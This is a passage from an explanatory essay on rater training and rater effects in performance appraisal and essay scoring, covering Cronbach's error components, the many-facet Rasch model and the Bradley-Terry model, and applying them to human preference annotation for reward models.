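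The frame-of-reference groups gave the most accurate ratings, and extra practice with feedback did not improve accuracy. The extra practice may have added little because the "no practice" group had already seen the standard applied at least once, in a demonstration video with expert scores and the reasons for them. Even without practice videos, the frame-of-reference programme took three and a half hours, compared with 30 minutes for the basic instructions. The result therefore may not mean that explanation matters more than practice.

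*Rater training* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested the parts of frame-of-reference training separately against a stricter control group than earlier researchers had used. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. Explaining the standard made raters agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

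The two results may not conflict as much as they seem to. People who can work out a standard from feedback may not need a lecture about it, and those who have had several hours of explanation with examples may not need much feedback. Practice with feedback looks like the safer part of a training programme to keep, because the positive result came from the experiment with the stricter control group.

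### Four kinds of accuracy

"More accurate" can mean several things. In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach showed how to divide a rater's overall error into four parts, which many appraisal researchers still use.

Suppose a rater scores $n$ people on $k$ qualities. Let $x_{ij}$ be the rater's score for person $i$ on quality $j$, and let $t_{ij}$ be the reference score. The error is

$$e_{ij} = x_{ij} - t_{ij}$$

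Write $\bar{e}$ for the average of all the errors, $\bar{e}_{i\cdot}$ for the average error on person $i$, and $\bar{e}_{\cdot j}$ for the average error on quality $j$. The four parts are:

$$\text{Elevation} = \bar{e}^{\,2}$$

$$\text{Differential elevation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\bar{e}_{i\cdot} - \bar{e})^2$$

$$\text{Stereotype accuracy} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j (\bar{e}_{\cdot j} - \bar{e})^2$$

$$\text{Differential accuracy} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_i\sum_j (e_{ij} - \bar{e}_{i\cdot} - \bar{e}_{\cdot j} + \bar{e})^2$$

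They add up to the mean squared error, which is the average of all the squared errors. Despite the names, all four measure error, so a lower number is better. (Researchers often report the square roots, which don't add up in this way.)

Elevation shows whether the rater is too severe or too lenient overall. Differential elevation shows whether the rater misjudges how good each person is compared with the others. Stereotype accuracy shows whether the rater misjudges how good the group is at one quality compared with another, for example by thinking everyone is better at planning than at communicating when the opposite is true. Differential accuracy shows whether the rater recognises each person's particular strengths and weaknesses.

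A small case with two people and two qualities shows how this works.

| | Quality 1: reference | Quality 1: rating | Quality 2: reference | Quality 2: rating | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | +0.5 |
| Average error | | 0 | | 0 | 0 |

The four errors are −1, 0, +1 and 0. Their squares are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the mean squared error is 0.5. The average error is zero, so elevation is zero and the rater is neither severe nor lenient. The average error on each quality is also zero, so stereotype accuracy is zero.

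The average errors for the two people are −0.5 and +0.5. Squaring these and averaging gives 0.25 for differential elevation. Person 1's reference scores average 4 and Person 2's average 3, but the rater's scores average 3.5 for both. If these were two chatbot answers and a developer preferred the one with the higher average, the rater's scores would produce a tie instead of a clear preference for the first answer.

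The last part, differential accuracy, is calculated by subtracting each person's average error from that person's two errors. The averages for the qualities are zero, so they don't affect the result. This leaves −0.5 and +0.5 for Person 1, and +0.5 and −0.5 for Person 2. Each square is 0.25, so differential accuracy is 0.25, and the two parts add up to the total of 0.5. The rater saw that Person 1 is stronger on the first quality and Person 2 on the second, but rated each difference as one point instead of two.

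Frame-of-reference training seems to improve both parts that are wrong in this example, differential elevation and differential accuracy. Woehr (1994), in *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training*, compared 174 people who had the training with 142 who had a control session, and the trained group did better on both.

Borman later used the name "differential accuracy" for a different measure, which takes one quality at a time and correlates the rater's scores for all the people with their reference scores. The correlations in the table of Pulakos's results are of this kind. A correlation is unaffected by a rater's severity, or by a rater making every difference half as large as it should be. In the small case above, the rater puts the two people in the right order on both qualities, so each correlation is a perfect 1, although Cronbach's measure shows an error. The case exaggerates the contrast,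 because a correlation between scores for only two people is nearly always 1 or −1, but the two measures can also disagree in larger groups.

Even Cronbach's four parts are averages, so they can hide where the errors are. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs*, found that these averages often obscured patterns that were visible in a closer look at the ratings. For instance, training might help people recognise average work without improving their judgment of excellent work, and a single figure for the whole set would not show this.

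### How large is the improvement?

Two meta-analyses have estimated the average effect of frame-of-reference training. Both use $d$, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. In Pulakos's experiment, for example, the average distance from the reference scores was 1.33 for the untrained group and 0.92 for the group with accuracy training. Dividing the difference of 0.41 by the typical spread within these groups, about 0.21, gives a $d$ of about 2. Effects this large are rare, and the averages across many experiments are much smaller.

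The first of the two reviews, *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994), compared the effects of four kinds of training on halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observational accuracy. Frame-of-reference training improved rating accuracy by an average of $d = 0.83$ compared with control training or no training. If accuracy is normally distributed in both groups, the average rater with this training is more accurate than about 80% of raters without it.

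In that review, behavioural observation training, which teaches people to watch carefully and take notes, improved rating accuracy about as much as frame-of-reference training did. Its effect was 0.77 on rating accuracy and 0.49 on observation accuracy. Far fewer researchers have studied it, so the estimate is less secure.

The second review, *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), had over four times as many studies and found a smaller average effect. It was $d = 0.50$, which would place the average trained rater ahead of about 69% of untrained ones. The largest improvements were in Borman's differential accuracy and in behavioural accuracy, which is how accurately raters report what a person did.

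Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report that Roch's team suggested the estimate might have fallen because of the number and size of the studies and the measures of accuracy they used. An average from a few small experiments is unstable, and small experiments with disappointing results are less likely to be published, so early estimates in many fields turn out too high. The choice of measure could also lower the estimate. If training improves correlations more than it improves distances, a review with more distance measures will produce a smaller average, even if the training works just as well.

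Neither meta-analysis shows exactly how much of the effect comes from the shared standard. If a control group watches a general video about appraisal while the trained group practises and gets feedback, the difference between them includes the benefit of practice. *Rater training* makes this criticism of the earlier experiments. The 0.50 is therefore best understood as the effect of the whole training programme. It is a moderate improvement, and many trained raters are still less accurate than the typical untrained one.

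### Shared categories and memory

The usual explanation for the effect is that training changes the categories people use to sort what they see. A person can't remember everything a manager does in nine minutes, let alone in six months. Someone who has learned "resolving conflict" as a category, with examples of good and bad behaviour, may notice relevant behaviour sooner and recall it more easily. Psychologists call such organised knowledge a schema.

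Pulakos based the accuracy training on research like Cohen's 1977 experiment, in which people watched a video of a woman doing everyday things outside work. Some believed she was a waitress and others believed she was a librarian. Both groups more accurately remembered details that fitted the supposed occupation than details that didn't. Frame-of-reference training is meant to replace categories like these with ones that suit the job.

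For years, researchers tested this explanation mainly by asking raters to write down everything they remembered. In Woehr's experiment, trained raters recalled more behaviours, and these covered more of the qualities they had to judge. Other researchers looked at whether people listed behaviours from the same category together, which would suggest that they had stored them together in memory. Gorman objected that this method uses only the order in which people remember things and shows little about how they think the behaviours are related.

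Gorman and Rentsch (2009), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy*, measured raters' schemas more directly and compared each one with a reference schema. Raters who had frame-of-reference training had schemas closer to the reference than raters who had control training. Raters with more accurate schemas also gave more accurate ratings. This is what the explanation predicts, but it doesn't prove that the better schemas caused the better ratings, because people who paid more attention during the session might have improved on both.

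Cohen's experiment also suggests that people who remember what fits a category may "remember" things that fit it but never happened. A rater who has decided that a manager is good at resolving conflict might later recall an apology the manager never made. Asking people to list what they remember is a poor way to catch such false memories. Sulsky and Day used a stricter test, asking raters to mark which behaviours on a list had occurred.

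Training can also affect rating and observation differently. In Cesare and Dickinson's experiment, frame-of-reference training produced the most accurate ratings, but the think-aloud method did best on one measure of how well raters spotted specific behaviours. An employer who has to tell someone exactly what they did wrong might care more about spotting those behaviours than about accurate scores.

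Memory is a smaller problem for preference annotators, because both answers are usually still on the screen. Frame-of-reference training could still help them, because besides improving memory, it teaches people which details matter and how much each should count. An annotator comparing two long answers, for example, has to decide whether an invented quotation outweighs a clearer structure. Most of these experiments used videos that people saw once, so it is unclear whether the training would help as much when raters can look back at the work.

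### Guidelines that only list biases

Some annotation guidelines warn people against common biases, such as favouring long answers, rewarding a confident tone or being impressed by formatting. Guidelines made up mainly of such warnings are a written form of rater error training. The appraisal experiments suggest that they could reduce the visible bias without making the labels more accurate, and might even make them less accurate. This is an inference, since none of these experiments used preference annotators. The nearest evidence on judging text comes from Clark and colleagues, who gave people brief instructions that included a warning about misleading style. The instructions did not significantly improve people's ability to recognise machine-written text.

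A warning could backfire. Suppose an annotator judges 100 pairs of answers, and the longer answer is better in 60 of them. The annotator likes long answers and picks the longer one in all 60 of those pairs and in 20 of the other 40, so 80 of the 100 labels are correct.

The developer notices the bias and tells the annotator not to favour long answers. The annotator now picks the longer answer only 60 times, which is how often it is actually better. But the developer didn't explain when a longer answer is better, so the annotator switches 20 choices more or less at random. On average, 15 of those switches make a correct label wrong, and only 5 correct a mistake. The measured length bias is gone, but accuracy has dropped from 80% to 70%.

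A real annotator would probably do better than this, because people don't switch at random and may recheck the pairs they were least sure about. Still, Pulakos's students did something similar when they spread out ratings they would have preferred to keep even.

Frame-of-reference training would address the same bias with examples. One pair might include a long answer that is better because the extra detail solves the user's problem. Another might include a long answer that is worse because it makes the same point three times. Annotators would then judge more pairs themselves, seeing the reference label and the reason for it after each one. To test this, a developer could randomly assign half of a group of new annotators to receive the list of warnings and the other half to receive the examples and practice, with equal training time. Both groups would then label new pairs that experts had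 already judged, including many in which the longer answer is better.

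## What does training change in essay scorers, and what does it leave?

Most of the appraisal experiments used students who rated videos for a researcher. Research on essay scoring more often studies people who score real exams, and its statistical methods separate a rater's severity from how consistently the rater applies it. Overall, training seems to make scorers more consistent without making them equally severe, though not all studies agree.

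### How a scoring operation trains its staff

A large testing programme may need hundreds or even thousands of people to score one exam. Before scoring starts, a few senior scorers read a sample of real student essays and agree on what each score should look like, a step called range-finding. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, describes how this worked for a practice writing test in the US state of Georgia. Four experts independently scored about 175 essays from 1 to 5 on ideas, organisation, style and conventions (grammar and mechanics). When at least three of the four gave the same score, that became the reference score. When they split two against two, they left the essay out because it was not clear enough to teach from.

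For each of the four qualities, the experts then chose 18 anchor papers, each with a short note explaining its score. They had agreed unanimously on most of these but deliberately included a few borderline cases. An essay that three experts scored 2 and one scored 3 was labelled "2+" to show trainees how good a 2 can be. Trainees then had frame-of-reference training, with essays instead of videos. They studied the anchor papers, then scored ten more essays for practice, reading the explanation after each one. They worked in groups of about 11 under a trainer, whom many organisations would call a scoring leader.

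Monitoring continues once live scoring begins. On an earlier Georgia exam, each rater scored at least 480 check essays that experts had already scored. Raters gave exactly the same score as the experts about 65% of the time.

Leaving out the essays that divide experts makes the standard easier to teach, but it gives trainees little practice with such essays, which they will meet in live scoring. This problem could be worse for an annotation team that trained only on clear pairs, since even the OpenAI researchers who trained the summary annotators agreed with one another on only about 73% of pairs.

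### Severity on a common scale

A rater with a low average may be severe or may simply have received weak essays. The many-facet Rasch model tries to separate these explanations by estimating the quality of every essay and the severity of every rater together. A facet is anything that can affect the score, such as the essay, the rater or the criterion. In its simplest form, the model is

$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = Q - D - S - T_k$$

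- $P(k)$ is the probability that a particular rater gives an essay the score $k$ on one criterion, and $P(k-1)$ is the probability of the score just below.
- $Q$ is the quality of the essay.
- $D$ is the difficulty of the criterion. It is higher for a criterion on which good scores are hard to get.
- $S$ is the severity of the rater.
- $T_k$ is the threshold for score $k$, or how hard it is to get that score instead of the one below.

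The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of the higher score, measured in logits. The terms on the right are also in logits, so a difference between two raters can be compared directly with a difference between two essays. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses this version to study people and language models as raters of summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give each rater separate thresholds, which lets them measure centrality as well as severity.

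Suppose an essay has a quality of 2 logits, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is also 0.5. For a rater of average severity, which analysts usually set at zero, the right side is $2 - 0.5 - 0 - 0.5 = 1$. The odds of a 4 against a 3 are $e^1$, or about 2.72 to 1, so a rater who gives one of these two scores will give the 4 about 73% of the time.

For a rater one logit more severe, the right side is 0, so the chance of the 4 drops to 50%. Another logit lowers it to 27%. Each extra logit divides the odds by 2.72, but it changes the probability less when the essay is clearly good or clearly bad. If the average rater has a 95% chance of giving an essay the 4, a rater one logit more severe still has an 87% chance.

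*A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* points out that raters don't all have to score every essay, but they need enough essays in common to link them. Severity in this model is relative. If everyone on a team is too generous, the average rater still has a severity of zero, so the model can show that raters differ but not who is right.

### Fit as a measure of self-consistency

Once the model has an estimate for each essay and rater, it predicts an average score for every combination and how much the actual scores should vary around it. Fit statistics compare these predictions with what the rater did. If $x$ is the actual score, $E$ the predicted average and $W$ the predicted variance, then the standardised error is

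$$z = \frac{x - E}{\sqrt{W}}$$

The two usual statistics, outfit and infit, average the squares of these errors over a rater's $N$ scores:

$$\text{Outfit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum z^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Infit} = \frac{\sum W z^2}{\sum W}$$

Infit and outfit should both be about 1. Suppose the model predicts an average score of 3.2 with a variance of 0.64. A score of 3 gives a $z^2$ of 0.06, but a score of 1 gives 7.6. If the rater scored 20 essays, that 1 adds nearly 0.4 to outfit. Infit is less sensitive to one very unexpected score and more sensitive to an accumulation of smaller deviations.

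A value well above 1 means the rater is more erratic than the model predicts, while a value well below 1 means the scores vary too little, perhaps because the rater gives almost everything a 3 or gives each essay the same score on every criterion. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) gives one rule of thumb that accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5 and a stricter one that accepts 0.7 to 1.3.

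Severity alone doesn't make a rater's fit worse, because the model predicts low scores from a severe rater. Researchers therefore use fit to measure self-consistency. But the model estimates an essay's quality from all the raters' scores, so a rater who consistently rewards a feature that colleagues ignore can also have poor fit.

### Raters before and after training

Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, applied the model to 16 raters, eight new and eight experienced, for an English placement exam at the University of California, Los Angeles. The raters scored overlapping subsets of 60 essays before and after training, on content, rhetorical control and language. Raczynski reports that during training they studied anchor papers that experts had scored and discussed the difficult ones as a group.

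Before training, the new raters in Cushing Weigle's study tended to be more severe and less consistent than the experienced ones. Afterwards the two groups were more alike and most raters were more consistent, but raters still differed significantly in severity. She concluded that training does more to make each rater consistent than to make different raters give the same score.

All 16 raters had the training, so practice alone may explain some of the improvement. Chance may also explain some of it, because a rater who looks unusually severe on one set of essays will often look less severe on the next. Practice and chance cast some doubt on the gain in consistency, but they don't explain the remaining differences in severity, since they should, if anything, have brought the raters closer together.

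Eckes cites the language-testing researcher Tim McNamara, who concluded in 1996 that training should aim to make raters internally consistent, and that testing organisations should accept stable differences between raters as "a fact of life" and compensate for them in some other way. Statisticians can correct for stable differences but not for erratic scoring.

*How do raters learn to rate?* (2023) followed 30 novices through a semester-long certification programme for an English writing placement test at a large US university. They took the programme in three groups between 2016 and 2018, and the researchers measured their agreement, consistency and severity over four rounds. In all three groups, performance went through three stages instead of improving steadily. The researchers compared the process to learning a language.

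The paper's keywords include "u-shaped learning curve", which describes a skill that gets worse before it gets better. Children learning English often say "went", then switch to "goed" once they notice the rule for past tenses, and later go back to "went". A new rater might similarly start with sound instincts, do worse while trying to apply every line of the rubric, and then recover. If so, a test given after a single session could measure a promising trainee at the low point. The programme had no untrained comparison group, so some of the development may have come from scoring more essays rather than from the training.

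### Differences among licensed scorers

Eckes studied the 29 raters who scored the writing section of TestDaF, the German exam, in April 2002. All were experienced teachers and specialists in German as a foreign language. They had met strict criteria to get a licence, trained on detailed guidelines, and worked under regular monitoring.

The raters' severity still ranged over 4.26 logits, about a third of the range of ability among test-takers. The thresholds between the exam's levels were roughly 3.5 and 3.9 logits apart, so moving an essay from the most lenient rater to the most severe was like lowering its quality by a little more than one level. If an average rater were equally likely to give an essay either of two levels, the most lenient rater would choose the higher one 89% of the time and the most severe 10% of the time, assuming they chose one of those two. Eckes calculated that 13.5%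 of test-takers would have received a different writing level if the exam had adjusted for severity.

The same raters were quite self-consistent. All 29 had fit values between 0.5 and 1.5, and none exceeded the stricter upper limit of 1.3. About a quarter had values below 0.7, which Eckes interprets as a possible sign of centrality or halo.

Raters' severity also depended on which criterion they were judging. In 38% of the combinations of rater and criterion, the scores differed substantially from what the rater's overall severity would predict. For combinations of rater and test-taker, the figure was only 4%. For example, a rater could be harsh about language but generous about how well the writer had dealt with the task. Telling that rater to be less severe overall would correct the language scores but make the task scores worse.

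Eckes measured these raters only once, after their training, so the spread might have been even wider without it. The 4.26-logit range depends on just two people, the most severe rater and the most lenient, but the other raters differed too. The analysis showed between nine and ten statistically distinct levels of severity. Some of those levels may be close together, because each rater scored between 29 and 206 test-takers, which is enough data to distinguish raters who differ only slightly. The 31 speaking-section raters had a narrower but still considerable range of 2.85 logits.

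### An experiment with a control group

Şata and Karakaya (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Rater Training on Rater Errors*, randomly assigned 64 student teachers of English at a Turkish university to a training group or a control group. None had scored essays before. Both groups spent three hours learning about the rubric, then scored 39 essays on 15 criteria. The training group then had four weekly one-hour sessions that combined rater error training with frame-of-reference training, and both groups scored the essays again. The final analysis included 22 trained raters and 23 controls.

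| Number of raters | Trained group, before | Trained group, after | Control group, before | Control group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither severe nor lenient | 5 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Severe | 7 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Lenient | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Showing centrality | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Showing halo | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The number of severe raters in the trained group fell from seven to three, but the number of lenient raters stayed at ten. The trained group also had more room to improve, since only five of its raters were neither severe nor lenient at the start. Even after training, 41% were neither, compared with 48% of the controls.

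Şata and Karakaya describe the effect on severity and leniency as large, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. However, their test compared the average change in each group, which doesn't show whether the trained raters moved closer together. The trained raters became 0.09 logits more lenient on average, and the controls became 0.09 logits more severe. The trained raters' average also moved further from zero, from 0.05 logits on the lenient side before training to about 0.14 afterwards. The fall in centrality is more encouraging, though it involves only a few people.

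The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting the gain in consistency that Cushing Weigle found. After the first round of scoring, the researchers excluded 12 raters whose scores fitted the model badly, and these raters probably had the most room to become more consistent. Another seven missed the second round, so the groups in the analysis were no longer quite the randomly assigned ones. The experiment also had no reference scores, so it can't show whether anyone became more accurate.

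Şata and Karakaya (2021) report in a second paper on the same experiment, *Investigating the Effect of Rater Training on Differential Rater Function*, that training reduced raters' tendency to score particular groups of writers higher or lower than their ability warranted. They also cite conflicting earlier results on this kind of bias. Training reduced raters' biases on particular criteria in a 2011 study by Fahim and Bijani, but had no significant effect on bias in a 2010 study by Kondo.

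### Individual feedback and online training

If raters still differ in severity after training, it seems natural to tell each of them how severe they are compared with the others. Group discussion may not do this well, because a rater can agree with everything the trainer says about an essay and keep scoring half a point low. The many-facet Rasch model can estimate each rater's severity and identify the criteria on which they are unusually harsh. Online training can also show raters, after every practice essay, how far their score was from the reference score.

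*Re-training writing raters online* (Knoch, Read and von Randow, 2007) compared online and face-to-face training for raters of a university's test of academic English. Raczynski describes the procedure. Eight raters trained by each method, and all 16 scored the same 70 essays before and after training. The online group worked alone, scoring practice essays, writing down their reasons, and comparing their scores and reasons with the official ones. The face-to-face group discussed the same material with trainers.

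Both methods brought the raters closer together in severity, and online training may have worked slightly better. Consistency changed little. Both groups were consistent from the start, and afterwards the online group seemed slightly more consistent and the face-to-face group slightly less. (Raczynski's summary differs on this point, and credits both methods with improving consistency.)

This is nearly the reverse of Cushing Weigle's result, in which consistency improved and differences in severity remained. The raters' backgrounds may explain part of the conflict, since Knoch and colleagues retrained people who were already more consistent than Cushing Weigle's beginners. The results on severity also conflict less than they appear to, because raters can move closer together and still differ significantly. But with 16 raters in each study, chance could also explain much of the difference.

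A 2010 comparison by Wolfe and McVay also favoured online training. Raczynski reports that their raters trained in a classroom, online at a scoring centre or online elsewhere, and then scored 400 responses that experts had already scored. The online groups were more accurate and showed less centrality. Neither this study nor the one by Knoch and colleagues assigned raters to training methods at random, so the people who trained online may have been better raters to begin with.

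Raczynski's own experiment removed that problem. It randomly assigned 66 raters, who had all worked on at least one scoring project, to self-paced or collaborative training. Both groups studied the same anchor papers and practice essays. Self-paced raters worked alone except for two individual meetings with a trainer, while the collaborative groups discussed the material throughout. The 62 raters who finished then scored the same 50 essays on the four qualities. Raczynski had expected discussion to help because raters could learn from one another as well as from the trainer.

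Training raters collaboratively rather than at their own pace made almost no difference to their accuracy. When scoring ideas, raters in both groups had about a 71% chance of matching the experts' score exactly. Collaborative training seemed to give a small advantage in scoring conventions, but this disappeared in a better-fitting analysis. When scoring organisation, the collaborative group did significantly worse on essays the experts had disagreed on. Most self-paced raters finished training in six hours, while collaborative training took nine.

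Raters' accuracy depended much more on the essay than on the type of training. Self-paced raters had a 79% chance of matching the experts' score for ideas when all four experts had independently agreed on it, and a 63% chance when one had disagreed. The figures for collaborative training were almost identical. More discussion evidently didn't help raters with essays that were hard even for experts, and some of the remaining "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

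With 62 raters, the experiment had only about a 20% chance of detecting a small difference between the methods. It also had no untrained group, so it compared ways of delivering training but couldn't show whether training works. For an annotation team spread across several countries, it is still useful evidence that working alone with good examples and explanations need not be much worse than meeting as a group. The effect of individual feedback is less clear, because the training methods in all three comparisons differed in several ways at once, such as pace and the amount of discussion.

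### Career scorers and temporary teams

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish are more optimistic about professional essay scorers than Eckes's results would suggest. They write that large rater effects are uncommon in the big, highly trained pools that testing organisations use, citing Nieto and Casabianca's *Accounting for Rater Effects With the Hierarchical Rater Model Framework* (2019).

That paper mainly presents a statistical method for tests with several sections, and its abstract doesn't report how common large rater effects were. It does report that scores improved substantially when the model accounted for rater effects, which would be surprising if these effects were always negligible. The two claims can both be true, since the results came partly from simulated data, in which researchers can set the size of rater effects. But the paper is weak support for a general claim about career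 scorers.

However, *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) warns that strong rater effects can persist despite strict quality control, and that rater training sometimes fails. Eckes cites a study by Fitzpatrick and colleagues in which differences in severity lasted for three years. He also cites Hoyt and Kerns's meta-analysis of 79 studies, in which raters' severity and their reactions to particular people accounted for an average of 37% of the variation in ratings. That average covers many kinds of rating, so it may overstate the problem for a well-run essay exam.

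A few unusual raters have less influence on the overall scores in a large pool. But a student whose essay goes to a severe scorer still gets a low mark, and a larger pool doesn't help a reward model when most of the raters share the same habit.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the many-facet Rasch model to the scores that 15 annotators gave summaries for OpenAI. Most annotators had severity close to zero, but three were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe annotators, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. Some of these estimates came from few ratings, and the annotators were scoring single summaries, not choosing between two. Still, the result looks much like those from essay scoring, where people also differed in severity after training for the same task.

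Career scorers may also owe some of their reliability to selection. Over several years, a testing organisation can stop rehiring people who score badly, and those who stay see many essays scored to similar standards. A team that an AI company hires for six weeks has no such history. Trainees in the semester-long certification programme for novice essay scorers did not improve steadily, so a short annotation project could end while some annotators are still learning. None of these studies tested this on preference annotators, who may learn faster because choosing between two answers can be simpler than scoring an essay.

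Training may also help temporary annotation teams more than career scorers if the teams are mostly beginners. In Cushing Weigle's study, the new raters started out less consistent than the experienced ones and partly caught up. The gain would depend on enough practice during training and on guidelines that stay the same long enough for people to learn them.

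## Which rater effects remain when a rater compares two answers?

Essay scorers still differ in severity after training. Most preference annotators choose the better of two answers instead of giving scores, and someone who is too harsh on both answers can still choose the right one. Asking for a choice therefore removes the effect of severity without any training. Most other rater effects remain, and some become harder to spot.

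### Why severity cancels

The usual model for comparisons, which developers also use to train reward models, is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer a quality $q$, and the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_A - q_B)}}$$

The difference in quality between the two answers is in logits, as in the many-facet Rasch model. Answer A wins half the time if the two are equally good, 73% of the time if it is better by one logit, and 88% of the time if it is better by two.

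Now suppose that a rater's impression of an answer is its quality, minus the rater's severity $S$, plus a random error $\varepsilon$. The rater picks A when the impression of A is better, so what matters is

$$(q_A - S + \varepsilon_A) - (q_B - S + \varepsilon_B) = q_A - q_B + (\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B)$$

A rater's severity applies equally to both answers, so it cancels out when the rater compares them. Cambridge Assessment's *Summary of rank ordering and paired comparisons research* gives the example of a severe judge who might think two pieces of work both deserve a B and a lenient judge who might think both deserve an A. The two judges can still agree on which piece is better.

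Louis Thurstone, who developed the theory of paired comparisons in the 1920s, came close to showing that a judge's leniency doesn't affect comparisons. He noticed that a judge in a generous mood will think slightly better than usual of both handwriting samples in a pair. Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, added the judge's mood to the equations and showed that it cancels out. By the same algebra, an annotator who drifts over a month by becoming harsher about everything will still make the same choices.

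Educational researchers often argue for comparisons on the grounds that a rater's severity cancels out, and *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement* cites Pollitt's 2012 work for this claim. But severity cancels out only if the same rater judges both answers and is equally severe about each.

### What does not cancel

Suppose two raters agree completely about the accuracy and style of two answers but disagree about how much accuracy matters.

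| | Accuracy | Style | Total if accuracy counts 0.7 | Total if accuracy counts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Answer B | 3 | 5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The first rater prefers A and the second prefers B, so their labels conflict whether or not either rater is making an error. If both raters were one point more severe, the first would give A 3.1 and B 2.6, the second would give A 2.5 and B 3.0, and neither choice would change. If $w$ is the weight on accuracy, A leads by $2w - 3(1 - w) = 5w - 3$, so a rater prefers A when $w$ is above 0.6 and B when it is below.

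Severity about a single quality also cancels if it lowers both answers' scores equally. If the first rater takes a point off every style score, both totals fall by 0.3. Many of the TestDaF raters were harsh on one criterion and generous on another, which would do less damage in comparisons. Deducting twice as much for every clumsy sentence is different, because it amounts to giving style more weight.

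Halo can reverse a choice. Suppose the first rater lets style pull each accuracy score halfway towards the style score. A's accuracy drops from 5 to 3.5 and B's rises from 3 to 4. The totals are now 3.05 for A and 4.3 for B, so the rater picks B. A rater with no halo who gave accuracy a weight of 0.35 would reach the same totals. A developer can't tell from the choices alone whether an annotator misjudged the facts or gave them little weight, although an annotator who misjudges facts needs practice in checking them and one who gives them little weight needs clearer priorities.

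Random inconsistency gets somewhat worse because the errors on both answers affect the choice. If the errors are independent and equally large, the difference between the two impressions varies about 1.4 times as much as a single impression. In the original example, if one point equals one logit, the first rater leans towards A by half a point and picks it only 62% of the time. If this rater saw the same pair twice, with no memory of the first time, the two labels would contradict each other 47% of the time. Close pairs are common in practice. Lambert gives an example in which ChatGPT offered two answers with nearly identical content.

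### Order effects

An order effect is a tendency to favour the answer in a particular position, such as the one on the right. It doesn't cancel, because only one of the answers gets the advantage. If $o$ is the advantage of the second position, the log odds of choosing A are

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = q_A - q_B \pm o$$

with a plus if A comes second and a minus if it comes first. Suppose A is really ahead by 0.5 and the second position is also worth 0.5. The rater picks A 73% of the time when it comes second and 50% of the time when it comes first. With random order, the average is 62%, almost the same as with no order effect. Randomising therefore keeps position from favouring one chatbot over another, but individual labels are still noisier than they would be without the effect.

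Preference data offer a little recent evidence on order effects. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared people's choices with those of three language models, with the answers in random order. People chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. All three models chose it more often than the first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so more than 60% of the time. A strong order effect shared by human annotators is therefore unlikely, but some could favour the first answer and others the second.

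*DIAL* (2026) estimates order effects separately from alignment with human preferences, but its judges are language models. A developer could check human annotators more simply by showing each of them some pairs again later with the order reversed. Randomising the order does not reduce what Lambert calls prefix bias, where the opening of an answer influences the choice too much.

### When a rater's state changes the choice

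A generous mood raises a rater's opinion of both answers equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison, but a change in what the rater values can still affect which answer they prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* adds the rater's state to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that an answer's quality for the same person can change under stress. An exhausted annotator might start to prefer reassuring answers to more useful ones.

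If such changes were independent and went in different directions, they would mostly average out over many labels. But collecting more labels wouldn't remove them if the working conditions pushed many annotators the same way. The paper proposes ways to test this hypothesis but reports no results.

### Which gains from training matter for comparisons?

Cronbach's four parts of rating error show which improvements in scoring would also improve choices. Take two works, 1 and 2, and compare them on one quality, $j$. The error in the perceived difference between them is

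$$e_{1j} - e_{2j} = (\bar{e}_{1\cdot} - \bar{e}_{2\cdot}) + (r_{1j} - r_{2j})$$

where $\bar{e}_{i\cdot}$ is the average error on work $i$, and $r_{ij}$ is the part of the error that differential accuracy measures.

The rater's overall average error and average error on quality $j$ cancel because they affect both works equally. In Cronbach's terms, differential elevation and differential accuracy still matter, but elevation and stereotype accuracy don't.

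In the earlier example, Person 1 deserved a 5 on the first quality and got a 4, while Person 2 deserved a 2 and got a 3. The rater therefore put Person 1 ahead by one point instead of three. One of the two missing points came from misjudging the two people overall, and the other from misjudging their particular strengths. The rater would still have picked Person 1, because an error in the difference changes the label only when it is large enough to reverse the order.

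In Woehr's experiment, frame-of-reference training improved both of the parts that matter for comparisons. It should therefore help people choose between answers as well as score them, but this is an inference, since the trainees gave ratings. Some benefits found in other experiments, such as the removal of leniency by Pulakos's accuracy training, would not help a developer who collects only choices. The correlation with the reference scores, which accuracy training also improved, is a better guide to whether training would improve choices.

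For the same reason, a developer who tests this training on annotators should count the pairs they order correctly rather than measure how far their scores are from the reference scores. The training could probably focus less on what separates a 3 from a 4 and more on what to do when one answer is more accurate and the other is clearer. Pulakos's later finding that training works best when it matches the judgment raters will make also suggests this.

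### How reliable are untrained judges?

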